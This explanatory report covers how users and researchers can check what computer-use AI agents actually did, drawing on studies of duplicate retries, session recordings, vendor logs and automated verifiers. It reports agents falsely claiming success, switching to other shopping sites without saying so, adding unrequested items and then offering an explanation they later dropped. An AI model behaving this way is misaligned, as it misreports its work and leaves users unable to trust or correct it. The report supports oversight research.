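### Why checking first can fail

It seems better to find out what happened before retrying. If the event site sends a confirmation email or has a public list of participants, the agent can check there. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested how well this works in 25,930 simulated runs. The agents called tools directly, for example to send emails or charge cards, rather than clicking through websites, so the exact rates may not apply to computer-use agents.

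When the server acted immediately and only its reply was lost, the six strongest models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs. They usually looked for the result of the first request before sending another. When the first request was still in progress and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and tried again, and then the first request went through as well.

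Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem in general. Suppose that in one case the network lost Anna's registration, and in another the server will process it after a long delay. Until the server does so, the agent sees the same error and the same list without Anna's name in both cases. To guarantee that she gets registered in the first case, the agent has to retry at some point. If the delay in the second case lasts beyond that point, the agent will retry there too and register her twice. *ADF-EA* (2026) proves a related result for operations that the service can neither deduplicate nor undo.

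Waiting before checking helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. With the 90-second delay, a program that waited two minutes got the correct result in 99% of runs. When the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a program that waited one hour did so in only 84%. An ordinary event site is unlikely to publish its maximum delay.

Li's stronger models duplicated 13% of requests when they had no way to look up the result, compared with 28% to 31% when they had an unreliable way. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. Anna can't see the event site's database, but she can call the organiser before anyone submits the form again.

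Li instructed the agents to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% for failures that a check could resolve, and from 58% to 71% for delayed requests. Anna might therefore tell her agent to register her only once and to ask her if it isn't sure whether the first attempt worked.

### How a key prevents duplicates

An idempotency key is a unique value, usually a long random code, that the sender attaches to a request. The server stores the key with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the server treats it as a retry and returns the earlier result instead of acting again. In the example, the server would not repeat the 10 registrations it had already processed, but would carry out the 10 it had never received.

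Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to send idempotency keys. The server can also store a fingerprint of the request's contents to reject a key reused for a different request. If a retry arrives while the first request is still in progress, the server should answer with a "conflict" error. Keys may expire, and a retry after that could create a duplicate.

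The proposal was still a draft in October 2026. Several payment companies, including Stripe, Adyen and PayPal, already use similar keys. But Jena and colleagues warn that a sender can't rely on a key unless the server is already known to respect it. A server that ignores the key would register Anna twice.

In Li's simulation, making keys available for every action reduced the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents retried delayed requests with the original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry.

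Agents can also pick the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a simulated timeout, the original key and a second, invalid key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original in 10 of 40 trials when the prompt described the invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when the prompt described it as an "Alternative key string". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

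An agent that works by clicking usually can't add a key to a form, so the website has to add it. Some sites do this by putting a one-time code in the form when the page loads. If the agent presses "Register" again on the same page, the browser sends the same code, and the server can recognise the repeat. If the agent reloads the form and fills it in again, the site may issue a new code and treat this as a second registration. Many forms contain hidden codes that only protect against forged requests, so finding a code doesn't mean that a retry is safe.

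An email address can serve the same purpose. If the event site allows one registration per address, a second attempt produces a message such as "You are already registered", from which the agent can also learn that the first attempt worked. This protection fails if the agent mistakes the message for an ordinary error and tries again with another of Anna's addresses.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified only if a key guarantees that it can't have a second effect, or if the agent has proof that the first attempt ended without an effect and can't have one later. An empty inbox doesn't prove this. A retry made without the key or the proof may still create no duplicate, so the absence of a duplicate doesn't show that the agent made a sound decision.

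### The Two Generals problem

The lost reply resembles a puzzle about two generals who can win a battle only if they attack together. They communicate by messenger, and the enemy may capture him. General A proposes an attack at dawn but won't attack without knowing that B received the message. B replies but won't attack without knowing that the reply arrived, so A has to confirm that too, and so on.

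*Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, by Halpern and Moses, includes a short proof that no number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan did guarantee one, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it could work. That number is at least one, because B doesn't know about the plan without a message. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Because the two must attack together, the other general has to attack even if it didn't. The plan would therefore work with one fewer message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest.

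If any message might get lost, no procedure can both lead to an attack in some cases and guarantee that neither general ever attacks alone. *Common knowledge revisited* states the theorem that under any correct procedure, neither general ever attacks. The generals can still make a failure very unlikely by sending many messengers. If B's answer reaches A, A also learns that B received the proposal.

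Registering for a workshop is easier than the Two Generals problem, because the server can register Anna without knowing whether the agent received its reply. The agent can keep sending the same request with the same key until a reply arrives. The server uses the key to recognize repeated requests, so Anna is registered exactly once, provided that the connection eventually works and the server still has the key.

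Suppose an agent must report either "registered" or "not registered" by a fixed time, and any message might get lost. No exchange between the agent and a server that accepts registrations can then guarantee that the report will match the server's list. Resending the request with an idempotency key does not change that, because every reply before the deadline might get lost.

The agent can avoid a false report by giving a third answer, such as "I submitted the form at 14:05, but the connection dropped and I don't know whether you are registered." Agents often fail to do this. In Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. After such a report, Anna would have had no reason to ask the organiser whether her name was on the list twice.

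## What a recording of the agent's session can prove

If Anna had a recording of her agent's session, she might be able to tell whether the browser sent the workshop registration before the connection dropped. Screenshots would show only the completed form and then an error page, but a log of the browser's network traffic would contain the request.

ClawBench, the April 2026 test of agents on live websites, records both. Its recordings contain much more than OpenAI and Anthropic say they give their users, so they are a good guide to the most a recording can prove.

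### How ClawBench captures a request

Zhang and colleagues based the 153 tasks on websites that participants said they used regularly. The tasks include ordering food, applying for jobs, writing reviews and sending messages. The agents act for a fictional user, Alex Green, who has a CV, a disposable email address and a fake credit card.

The software recognises each committing request by a rule that an annotator wrote after doing the task by hand. One task is to create a poll on the scheduling site Doodle with four possible times for an hour-long meeting. The rule for this task describes a POST request containing four 60-minute options.

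When an agent attempts the task, a browser extension logs its clicks and typing and takes screenshots. A second program uses Chrome's debugging interface to pause each outgoing request and compare it with the rule. If a request matches, the program saves and cancels it, and the run ends. The program can read contents that the user's internet provider could not, because it intercepts requests inside the browser, before they are encrypted.

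In 153 runs by people, the software blocked every annotated request that they reached, and it never blocked navigation traffic by mistake. It probably didn't capture a request in all 153 runs, because some tasks need a working payment card, such as ordering Pad Thai on Uber Eats. For those tasks, Zhang and colleagues use a placeholder rule that no request can match, and the run continues until the time limit.

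In 1,224 agent runs with eight models, the software captured a committing request 111 times, but the published success rates imply about 215 passes. More than 100 runs must therefore have passed on other evidence, such as screenshots and the log of clicks. The scoring rules allow this in some cases, for instance when a site requires phone verification that the agent can't complete.

A rule can also match the wrong request. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was buying a cleanser and a serum from Soko Glam, a skincare shop. While the agent was filling in the checkout form, the page sent a preliminary request with empty address and phone fields, which triggered the rule. The recording ends while the agent is partway through typing the street name. Zhang and colleagues present this as an example of an agent never committing to the purchase. But a match normally ends the run, so their software may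 have stopped the agent.

### What the five layers add

ClawBench saves five kinds of evidence, which Zhang and colleagues call layers. The last column of the table applies them to the gutter enquiry from the section on contact forms.

| Layer | What it contains | What it could add for the gutter enquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Video | The whole session, at 15 frames per second | An error message that appeared only briefly |
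| Screenshots | A timestamped image for each browser action | The form just before the agent pressed "Send" |
| Network traffic | Every request, with its headers and contents | The values sent, including those in hidden fields |
| Agent messages | The model's reasoning, text and tool calls | Why the agent described the job as urgent |
| Browser actions | Clicks, typing, scrolling and page loads | Whether the agent pressed "Send" once or twice |

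The layers of a recording can contradict each other. In a DoorDash task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 filled the cart with a Big Mac and Chicken McNuggets and wrote, "Both items are correct." Someone who read only the agent's messages would have expected the food to arrive, but the request the agent later triggered lacked the cart's ID, so DoorDash could not have placed the order.

In another task, on the website of the charity Make-A-Wish, the same model entered a phone number that wasn't in Alex's data, but the automated judge still passed the run. A real user who looked at the form's contents would probably notice straight away that the phone number was wrong, and would then know why nobody had called back.

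Some agents also switched websites without saying so. In several runs, an agent that was meant to order through Uber Eats tried to order through DoorDash or SkipTheDishes instead. A user who checked only Uber Eats would find no record of the attempt, so even a plain list of the sites visited would be useful.

The log of browser actions may help show whether the user or the agent typed something in a browser they share. The agents in ClawBench left 3 to 16 milliseconds between keystrokes, compared with about 200 to 270 for people, and produced no mouse movements. An agent that pastes text or types at a human pace would be harder to identify.

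### How many runs reached the final step

In the April 2026 results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, passing 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. For six of the eight models, many failed runs reached the final confirmation step but never sent the committing request. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of Sonnet's failures. A bot check interfered in 8 of them, and 7 stopped before the final submission, including the Soko Glam run.

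An agent that stops at this point may leave a full cart and no order. If it then reports success, the user may not notice until the delivery fails to arrive.

Scores were much higher by May, when Zhang and colleagues had rerun the original tasks using Hermes, a different program for connecting a model to the browser. Sonnet 4.6 now passed 56.9% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 25.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 61.4%. Two of these models were also in the first test, so much of their improvement probably came from the new program, although the websites may have changed too. The lists don't include newer models that may well do better, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI now uses in its examples for developers.

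Zhang and colleagues check a second set of 130 tasks in two steps. They first check whether the software captured a request that matches the rule. A language model then judges whether the request's contents fulfil the instruction, so an agent that enters the wrong delivery address fails even if the request went to the right place. Claude Opus 4.7 triggered the rule in 71 of the 130 runs. The judge accepted 58 runs under a lenient standard and 32 under a strict one that treats anything ambiguous as wrong. Someone therefore still has to compare a captured request with the instruction, and automated judges make mistakes when they do this.

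### What a request and a reply can show

Because ClawBench cancels the committing request, its recording shows what the agent would have sent. If ClawBench let the request through, the recording would show what the browser tried to send, but the connection could still fail before the request reached the server, as may have happened with Anna's workshop registration.

A recorded reply normally shows that the server received the request, and it includes what the server returned, such as an order number or an error code. But the reply may be misleading. Netlify's server returned a success code for Joel Rubin's test messages even though it discarded them. A recording of the request would have been more informative than the reply, because it would have shown the phone number in the honeypot field.

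A recording of the agent's session doesn't show what the server did afterwards. A perfect recording of a checkout at Angie Chua's shop would look the same whether she later shipped the order or cancelled it.

A log can also provide evidence that something did not happen. If it covers the whole session and contains no request that could have placed an order, the agent almost certainly did not place one through that browser. But the agent may also be able to act outside the browser. OpenAI says ChatGPT may use a connected app instead of its cloud browser when the app can do the task directly, and a log of the browser's traffic would miss an email sent that way. ClawBench prevents some actions outside the browser by blocking command-line tools that could contact websites without it.

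Anna can rely on a recording of the agent's session if she made it herself, but to convince someone else she would need something like a signature from the shop or its bank.

### Logging requests in everyday use

Chrome's debugging interface can release a held request as well as cancel it. A program for everyday use could copy the request, let it continue and then copy the server's reply. For the gutter enquiry, the entry might contain the time, the address of the roofer's form, the name, phone number and message that the agent entered, an empty honeypot field, and a reply with code 200. This would show whether the browser sent the committing request and give Anna the exact text.

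Finding the right request is harder, since nobody has written a rule for the roofer's website. During the agents' runs, ClawBench recorded 177,687 other requests, about 145 per run, that used methods normally meant for making changes, such as POST. Most were bot checks, requests for data, or requests to advertising and tracking companies.

Searching for words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" doesn't solve this. Of those requests, 464 contained such terms, but Zhang and colleagues inspected them by hand and found that none had carried out an irreversible action. They did things like preview prices and load payment forms. A program that flagged all 464 would have raised four false alarms for every committing request captured. Searching for text the agent typed, such as a phrase from Anna's message, might work better, though some sites also send drafts while the user is still typing.

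People with some technical knowledge can already make such a log by hand. Chrome's developer tools have a "Network" panel that lists a tab's requests and replies and can export them to a file. The user has to open the panel before the agent submits the form and set it to keep entries when the page changes. This works in the user's own browser, but not in one that runs on a vendor's computer.

#### The privacy cost

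A full log of a checkout can contain the buyer's name, home address, phone number and card details. Login requests may contain passwords. The headers often include the cookies that keep the user signed in, so someone who steals the file may be able to use the account without a password. ClawBench largely avoids the problem by using a fictional person, but Zhang and colleagues still warn that anyone who releases the recordings should remove credentials first.

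A program could reduce the risk by saving only the request that places the order and its reply, without cookies, and deleting both once the parcel arrives. Many shops have a payment company collect the card number in a separate part of the page. For those shops, the program could skip requests to that company and still record the order.

If the program blanked out every phone number and address in the log, Anna could not discover that the agent had entered the wrong ones. Keeping the log on her own device would let her see those details without giving the agent's vendor another copy.

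### What users can retrieve from the vendors

OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots and browsing history until the user deleted them. OpenAI said that deleting a chat also deleted its screenshots, and that it would remove both from its systems within 90 days.

ChatGPT agent took no screenshots while the user was controlling the browser. This protected passwords, but if the user took over to enter a card number and then pressed "Place order", the screenshots would not show the order going through.

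OpenAI now directs these users to ChatGPT Work, which it introduced on 9 July 2026. Work users follow the cloud browser's progress in the conversation. According to OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Business catatan rilis*, Work conversations in the cloud sync between devices, while local ones stay on the computer.

How long data is kept depends on where it is stored. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace's retention policy removes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it keeps them for security or legal reasons or has already separated them from the account. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* explains that files saved in ChatGPT's Library are separate copies, which users have to delete themselves.

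The sites an agent visited may not be in the history the user normally checks. ChatGPT's desktop app has a built-in browser that does not use the user's Chrome profile, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. Sites visited in that browser should therefore be missing from Chrome's history, and the user can erase the record of those visits in the app's settings.

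OpenAI also offers Computer History, an opt-in feature that helps ChatGPT recall earlier work in the apps and websites the user has chosen to include. According to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*, it can draw only on activity it captured. Turning it on after a suspicious order would therefore not recover the session in which the order was placed.

When another company builds an agent on OpenAI's models, the record of a session may be spread across several companies. The developer's software sends screenshots or page text to OpenAI, and a third company with its own data policy may run the browser. Developers can tell OpenAI not to store a request, but OpenAI warns that this does not stop all retention. A user who wants to get a copy of the session or have all copies deleted may have to ask each company.

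#### Gaps in business logs

Businesses often need to know what an employee's agent did, and vendors' logs have had large gaps. In March 2026, Anthropic's audit logs, data exports and Compliance API, which businesses use to retrieve records, did not cover its agent product, Cowork. Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* said that Cowork stored conversations on users' own computers, and told organisations that needed an audit trail not to use it for regulated work.

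Anthropic has since closed much of this gap for businesses on its Enterprise plan. They can retrieve a transcript of each Cowork session, according to *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*. The transcript includes the prompts, responses and content of tool calls, along with the user's identity and timestamps. The feature is still in beta, and the announcement doesn't mention screenshots or network traffic.

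The transcript is much more useful for checking an order than the ordinary audit log. According to Anthropic's *Access audit logs*, an export covers the past 180 days but identifies chats by number, without their titles or contents, so an auditor could see that a chat existed but not that the agent had bought a kettle in it. Businesses can also have Cowork send detailed activity data to their own systems, but Anthropic says nothing is sent by default, so an administrator has to set this up before anything goes wrong.

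OpenAI's business logs left out ChatGPT agent's individual actions, and they may still have a similar weakness. For the newer agents that companies can set up in ChatGPT, the logs include prompts, messages written by the agent, generated files, and metadata about its runs and its use of connected apps, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Metadata might show that the agent used a mail app at 14:05 without showing what it wrote.

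ChatGPT agent's help page doesn't mention network traffic either. So users of these products can often find out what the agent saw and wrote, but probably not what the browser sent in a hidden field.

### Logged-out modes and missing records

Some agents can work without access to the user's accounts. OpenAI's browser Atlas has offered a logged-out mode for its agent. In this mode, an agent tricked by a malicious web page can't read the user's email or order from a shop where the user has saved a card.

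Because of the same separation, the agent has to check out as a guest or write through a contact form, so its actions don't appear in the user's order histories or sent folders. The vendors don't appear to have measured how many records users lose this way.

In July 2026, OpenAI told users to use its cloud browser only on public websites that required neither sign-in nor payment. It suggested asking businesses for quotes through public forms, which leave no copy of the request in the user's sent folder. In August, Notebookcheck reported that the browser could handle sites that require a login. When the agent reaches a login page, it stops and the user enters the password in a form.

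Signing in also lets the agent do more things that the user didn't ask for. In a logged-out session, Anna at least knows that the agent hasn't sent anything from her mailbox. A reasonable compromise is to sign in only to the site where the task needs a record. Anna could, for instance, let the agent use her kettle shop account but not her email.

By default, ChatGPT Work asks the user for permission before it uses a website, according to MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*. The approvals also give the user a rough list of places to check, even if the agent later mentions only one of them.

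OpenAI advised users of ChatGPT agent to clear the remote browser's data after sensitive sessions. This is good for security, but the deleted cookies might have been the only way to open a guest order's status page or see a comment awaiting approval, so users should save the order number and any links first. In Atlas, by contrast, deleting all chats removes the conversations but leaves the cookies, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy*. The user loses the agent's account of what it did, while the browser may stay signed in.

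### The order of 72 eggs

In November 2026, Matt Smith of the investment firm Rebellionaire received 72 eggs he had not asked for after giving his AI agent a photo of his shopping list. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a screenshot of the conversation that followed, in which the agent said it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out".

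Smith asked why. The agent answered, "I can't find any note explaining why I chose 4." It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. Smith pointed out that his list didn't include eggs, and the agent agreed that it had added them without any reason.

The delivery made it clear that four cartons had been ordered, and the shop's order page would presumably have shown the same. If the agent's statement about the cart is right, Smith could also have caught the mistake at checkout, which he completed himself. But there was no record of how the eggs got into the cart.

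The agent's explanations are poor evidence of that. It offered the first one only after failing to find a note and dropped it as soon as Smith objected. Messages saved while the agent was shopping would be better evidence because it wrote them before anyone complained, but they might contain nothing about eggs.

A log of clicks and screenshots could narrow down the cause. It might show that the agent chose a quantity of four, that it pressed "Add to cart" four times because the page was slow to respond, or that the eggs were already in the cart from an earlier session. If the log showed the agent searching for eggs and choosing four cartons, Smith would know what it had done, but perhaps not why.

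## How well automated judges detect false reports of success

A recording of an agent's session helps only if someone reviews it, and few people will go through 50 screenshots to check whether an enquiry was sent. Researchers usually leave this to an automated judge, a language model that receives the task and the recording and decides whether the agent succeeded. Users could run such a judge on their own agents' sessions, but its reliability depends mostly on the evidence it has.

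### How often agents report success falsely

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' reports with the databases the agents were supposed to change. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop or a telecom company. The agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records with software tools rather than by clicking through websites. A run passes if the database ends up in the right state.

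Of 9,876 runs by eight models, 1,730 failed. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the agent's last message used phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" and did not admit a problem. By this measure, agents falsely reported success in 45% of failed airline runs, 47% of retail and 3% of telecom. The labels matched a hand check in 91.5% of 200 failures.

These percentages are shares of failures, but a user who reads "Done!" wants to know how often such reports are false. The data contain 616 failed runs that were reported as successes and 8,146 runs that succeeded. If every successful run ended with a report of success, about 7% of the reports were false. GPT-5.2 falsely reported success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen's reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

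The rate was higher in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. Agents write "success" or "fail" into a database field when they finish, and in 1,425 of 1,879 failed runs (75.8%) they wrote "success". Advani's count excludes all runs that ended without a status and two agent designs that never wrote "fail". The models were also old, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

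*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six mock websites in Russian. Each site logs an event when it registers an action, such as adding an item to the basket. An agent passes the task of buying an economy train ticket only if the log shows the right stations, date, train and fare, the ticket in the basket, and a successful payment. An agent that gets only the fare wrong meets six of the seven conditions and fails.

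When GPT-5.6 Luna ran in the program OpenManus, it signalled that it had finished all 152 tasks, but according to the logs it had completed only 59%. In another program, OpenHands, the same model signalled that it had finished 64% of tasks and completed 63%. False success therefore depends on the software around the model as well as on the model. The signal shows only that the agent declared itself finished, so in some of these runs the agent may have admitted a problem in its final message.

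Agents also failed to report tasks they had completed. Gemini 3.8 Flash, running in OpenHands, ended 18 of its 87 successful runs without signaling success. A user who gets no report of success might tell the agent to try again, and if the task was a guest order, the agent could buy the same item twice.

### Why simple judges miss false successes

Advani measured the judges by their area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). If a judge scores each run by how likely it is to be a false success, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

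On tau2-bench, Advani tried five models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with several prompts each. The highest score, 0.640, came from Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the full task specification, including the expected actions, raised its score only from 0.576 to 0.632, so missing information about the task was not the main problem.

Confident language seems to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of the outcome. A false success always ends with such a claim. In AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing messages, the judges appeared to take a long series of actions as a sign of success, even if the agent had only read data.

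The best AppWorld judge scored only 0.54. All 200 test runs were failures; the agent falsely reported success in half of them and admitted failing in the other half. A judge that correctly marked all 200 as failures, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, so a low score on this test does not show that a judge misses failures.

Simple text classifiers did much better. They count words and word pairs in a run, or the commands the agent sent, and learn from labelled examples which ones are typical of false successes. On tasks outside the training examples, they reached about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. But the AppWorld classifier, too, only had to separate false successes from admitted failures, and the agent's own status already distinguishes them.

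When the tau2-bench classifier flagged 10% of runs, it caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its warnings were false alarms. In 1,000 runs with 70 false successes, it would flag 100 runs and catch 50 of the 70. Advani reports that the best judge caught only 13% when it flagged the same share. This comparison is biased against the judge because nearly half the runs in its test set were false successes, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about a fifth of them by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on how common false successes are, so the classifier's 0.83 against the judge's 0.64 is better evidence that the classifier was superior.

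Anna could not easily use such a classifier. Classifiers trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, scored only about 0.69. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest one's score rose to between 0.79 and 0.83. Building one for contact forms would require knowing which of a few hundred enquiries had arrived, and senders can't find that out.

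The low telecom rate may point to a remedy. In those tasks the simulated customer can check the result independently, for instance whether a phone works again, and can contradict an agent that claims success too early. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, has just 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways. For example, an agent that can't repair a connection may be more likely to pass the customer to a human than one that can't issue a refund. A good test would run the same tasks with and without the customer's ability to check the result.

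### The Universal Verifier

In April 2026, Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reported far better results for a judge they call the Universal Verifier. It reads the recording of a computer-use agent's session in several steps:

1. A language model writes a list of criteria from the task alone, so that it can't adapt them to what the agent did.
2. A model scores every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion, and the verifier picks the most relevant ones for closer study.
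3. The verifier scores the criteria without the screenshots and then again with them, to find claims that the screenshots contradict.
4. It looks for side effects and decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

This takes a lot of computation. A session with 47 screenshots needed 65 calls to a language model. But the method can find errors that people easily overlook. One agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved a score by 6.2%, when the figure on the page the agent had visited was 2.8%.

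Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft model. Microsoft's annotators labelled one set of 140 runs, and annotators working through the company Browserbase labelled the other set of 106. Each cell in the table gives the number for Microsoft's set first, then the number for Browserbase's.

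| Judge | Failed runs it passed (false positives) | Successful runs it rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebJudge | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| Universal Verifier | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

The 8% figure is probably the better guide to new tasks, because the developers had used Microsoft's set to improve the verifier. Some of the Universal Verifier's advantage over WebVoyager also comes from its newer language model. When Rosset and colleagues gave WebVoyager the same model, GPT-5.2, its false-positive rates fell to 10% and 28%, although it rejected more of the successful runs. The Universal Verifier itself rejects nearly a third of the runs that people consider successful, so if Anna repeated an errand whenever it marked the errand as failed, she would send many enquiries twice.

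### What the human labellers could see

Advani's results make automated judges look nearly useless, while those of Rosset and colleagues make a good one look almost as reliable as a person. This is partly because Advani asked mostly older models for a verdict in a single prompt, without the Universal Verifier's separate steps. The studies also used different standards of truth, since Advani checked the judges against a database, and Rosset and colleagues used people's opinions of a recording.

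The Browserbase annotators saw the task, the list of criteria and the agent's recorded session, but had no access to the databases of the websites the agent had visited. After giving a first opinion, they saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and could change their minds. The published comparison uses these later labels. The annotators changed 34 judgements about the outcome, 31 of them from success to failure in agreement with the verifier. The verifier's false positive rate was low even against the first opinions, at 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had at first considered successful, compared with 35% after they revised their labels.

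Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had given credit for a list of services at a parcel shop because they sounded normal, and then realised that no screenshot showed them. A careful verifier can correct mistakes that people make when they read recordings, but neither people nor verifiers can correct a recording that is itself misleading.

If the roofer's website silently discards the gutter enquiry, the run still looks successful in the screenshots. The annotator and the verifier both label it a success, so it counts as a correct judgment by the verifier.

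In the invented example of 1,000 contact form enquiries, 100 never arrived, but 70 of those still produced a confirmation page. If the agents filled in every form correctly, and both the annotator and the verifier go by the confirmation page, the verifier would match all of the annotator's labels. It would still pass 70% of the enquiries that never reached the roofers' inboxes.

A run can even count as a success when the agent has not ordered anything. Rosset and colleagues consider it correct for an agent to stop just before a transaction if the user has not given permission to complete it. One task was to find the best face wash according to two magazines and buy it on Amazon, and the criteria called for the agent to stop at the point of purchase. A verdict of "success" on such a task therefore doesn't show whether an order was placed.

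The two studies are therefore compatible. A good verifier can tell quite reliably whether a recording supports the agent's report, but the recording may not show what happened on the server. A fairer comparison needs web tasks with both screenshots and a programmed check of the result. Sun and colleagues at Google and the University of Hong Kong, who developed VeriCUA, used 715 recorded runs of such tasks from WebArena, a collection of test websites. Three existing judges agreed with the official checks in 75% to 81% of cases, and VeriCUA agreed in 83%.

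### Checking the state after the agent stops

Some newer verifiers inspect what the agent left behind after it finished, as well as the recording. On a simulated Android phone, for example, VeriCUA can read files, settings and the databases of individual apps. In one case the user asked for one video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Two simpler judges accepted the report, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

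VeriCUA marked 5% to 14% of failed runs as successful across the phone, a desktop computer and a set of scientific programs. A judge given only the final screenshot did so for 15% to 28%. VeriCUA also rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) independently gave the name VeriCUA to a different system, also released in October. One model selects what to check, and a second model, the probe, clicks through the live programs to look for the answer. One task was to switch off a feature in a presentation program, and the recording did not show the relevant setting. The first model directed the probe to "Tools" and then "Options", and the probe found the setting in two steps.

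This system agreed with the official results in 82% of desktop runs but only 63% of runs on test websites. The same design with an untrained model controlling it agreed in 61.5% of the website runs, so training hardly helped there. The web probe has to stay on the test sites, and its instructions forbid it from sending, submitting or buying anything. Otherwise it might complete the task itself or place a second order.

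Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *StateAct*, built a similar check into an agent at Salesforce that works mainly by writing code. When the agent tries to finish, a separate model receives only the user's instruction and access to the computer, so it can't be misled by the agent's account of what it did. In one case, this model found that only 8 of 14 events had reached the calendar and sent the agent back to work.

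The check still missed most failures. It passed 68 of the 76 tasks with an imperfect result and rejected the other 8, along with one task that was fine. It was good at noticing missing or unsaved files but usually missed wrong values, because it tended to read the same sources in the same way as the agent. Suppose Anna's agent misreads the length of the gutter in a photo and asks for a quote for 8 metres instead of 18. A verifier that misreads the photo in the same way will approve the enquiry, even if it has access to the roofer's inbox.

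#### What a user could read instead

All these systems depend on access that researchers have to their own test environments.

| System | What it reads | Who could read the equivalent for a guest order |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | Screenshots and a log of the agent's actions | The user, with a good recording |
| VeriCUA (Sun and colleagues) | Files, settings and app databases | The shop |
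| VeriCUA (Wang and colleagues) | Live screens after the agent has stopped | The user, if some page still shows the order |
| StateAct | Saved files, application data and page structure | The shop, for the stored order |
| WebPageBench | The site's own log of events | The shop |

A verifier with full access to Anna's laptop could read every file on it and still not find the shop's order table or the roofer's inbox. Sun and colleagues point out that live access helps only in environments that the people running the check can set up for it, which the user of a live website can't do.

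A probe that operates the screen comes closest to a check Anna could run herself. It could open a guest order's status page or look for a comment on a blog while logged out. But it would need permission to fill in a lookup form, which Wang and colleagues' instructions, taken literally, forbid. Starting the probe before the agent's browser closes and loses its cookies would also help. With an ordinary contact form, the probe may have only the confirmation page or an empty form to check.

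### When a verifier should answer "cannot tell"

A verifier that lacks evidence can guess or abstain by answering "cannot tell". Sun and colleagues let VeriCUA abstain when it inspects a live machine, and report how often it reached a decision and how often those decisions were right.

| Test environment | Runs it decided | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Android phone | 82% | 95.1% |
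| Desktop computer | 78% | 88.7% |
| Scientific programs | 70% | 91.6% |

Out of 100 phone tasks, VeriCUA would judge about 78 correctly and 4 wrongly, and leave 18 undecided. Much of its ability to decide phone tasks came from reading files and databases. When it could inspect only the screen, it decided 45% of the runs.

On recorded WebArena runs, VeriCUA had enough evidence to reach a decision in 33% of cases from screenshots alone, and in 75% when the recording also contained the accessibility tree that screen readers use. When it can't settle a recorded run, it falls back on a first impression that a model formed before the detailed check. Overall accuracy was 80% with or without the accessibility tree, so that figure doesn't show that most of the verdicts based on screenshots were partly guesses.

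Guessing can make sense in training, where developers need a verdict on every run. The system built by Wang and colleagues can answer "uncertain", but its training discourages this as a final answer. After using the probe, the model gets a reward of 0.7 for a correct verdict, −0.3 for a wrong one and −1 for leaving the case open. Even a wrong verdict therefore earns more than leaving the case open. In a later test, the trained version left 0.4% of cases open, compared with 1.9% for the untrained one.

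A verifier for users needs a different scoring rule. Suppose it gets 1 point for a correct verdict, loses *w* points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If *q* is the probability that its verdict is correct, giving a verdict has a higher expected score than abstaining only when *q* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). Its designers would have to set *w* to 9 to limit it to verdicts that are at least 90% likely to be correct.

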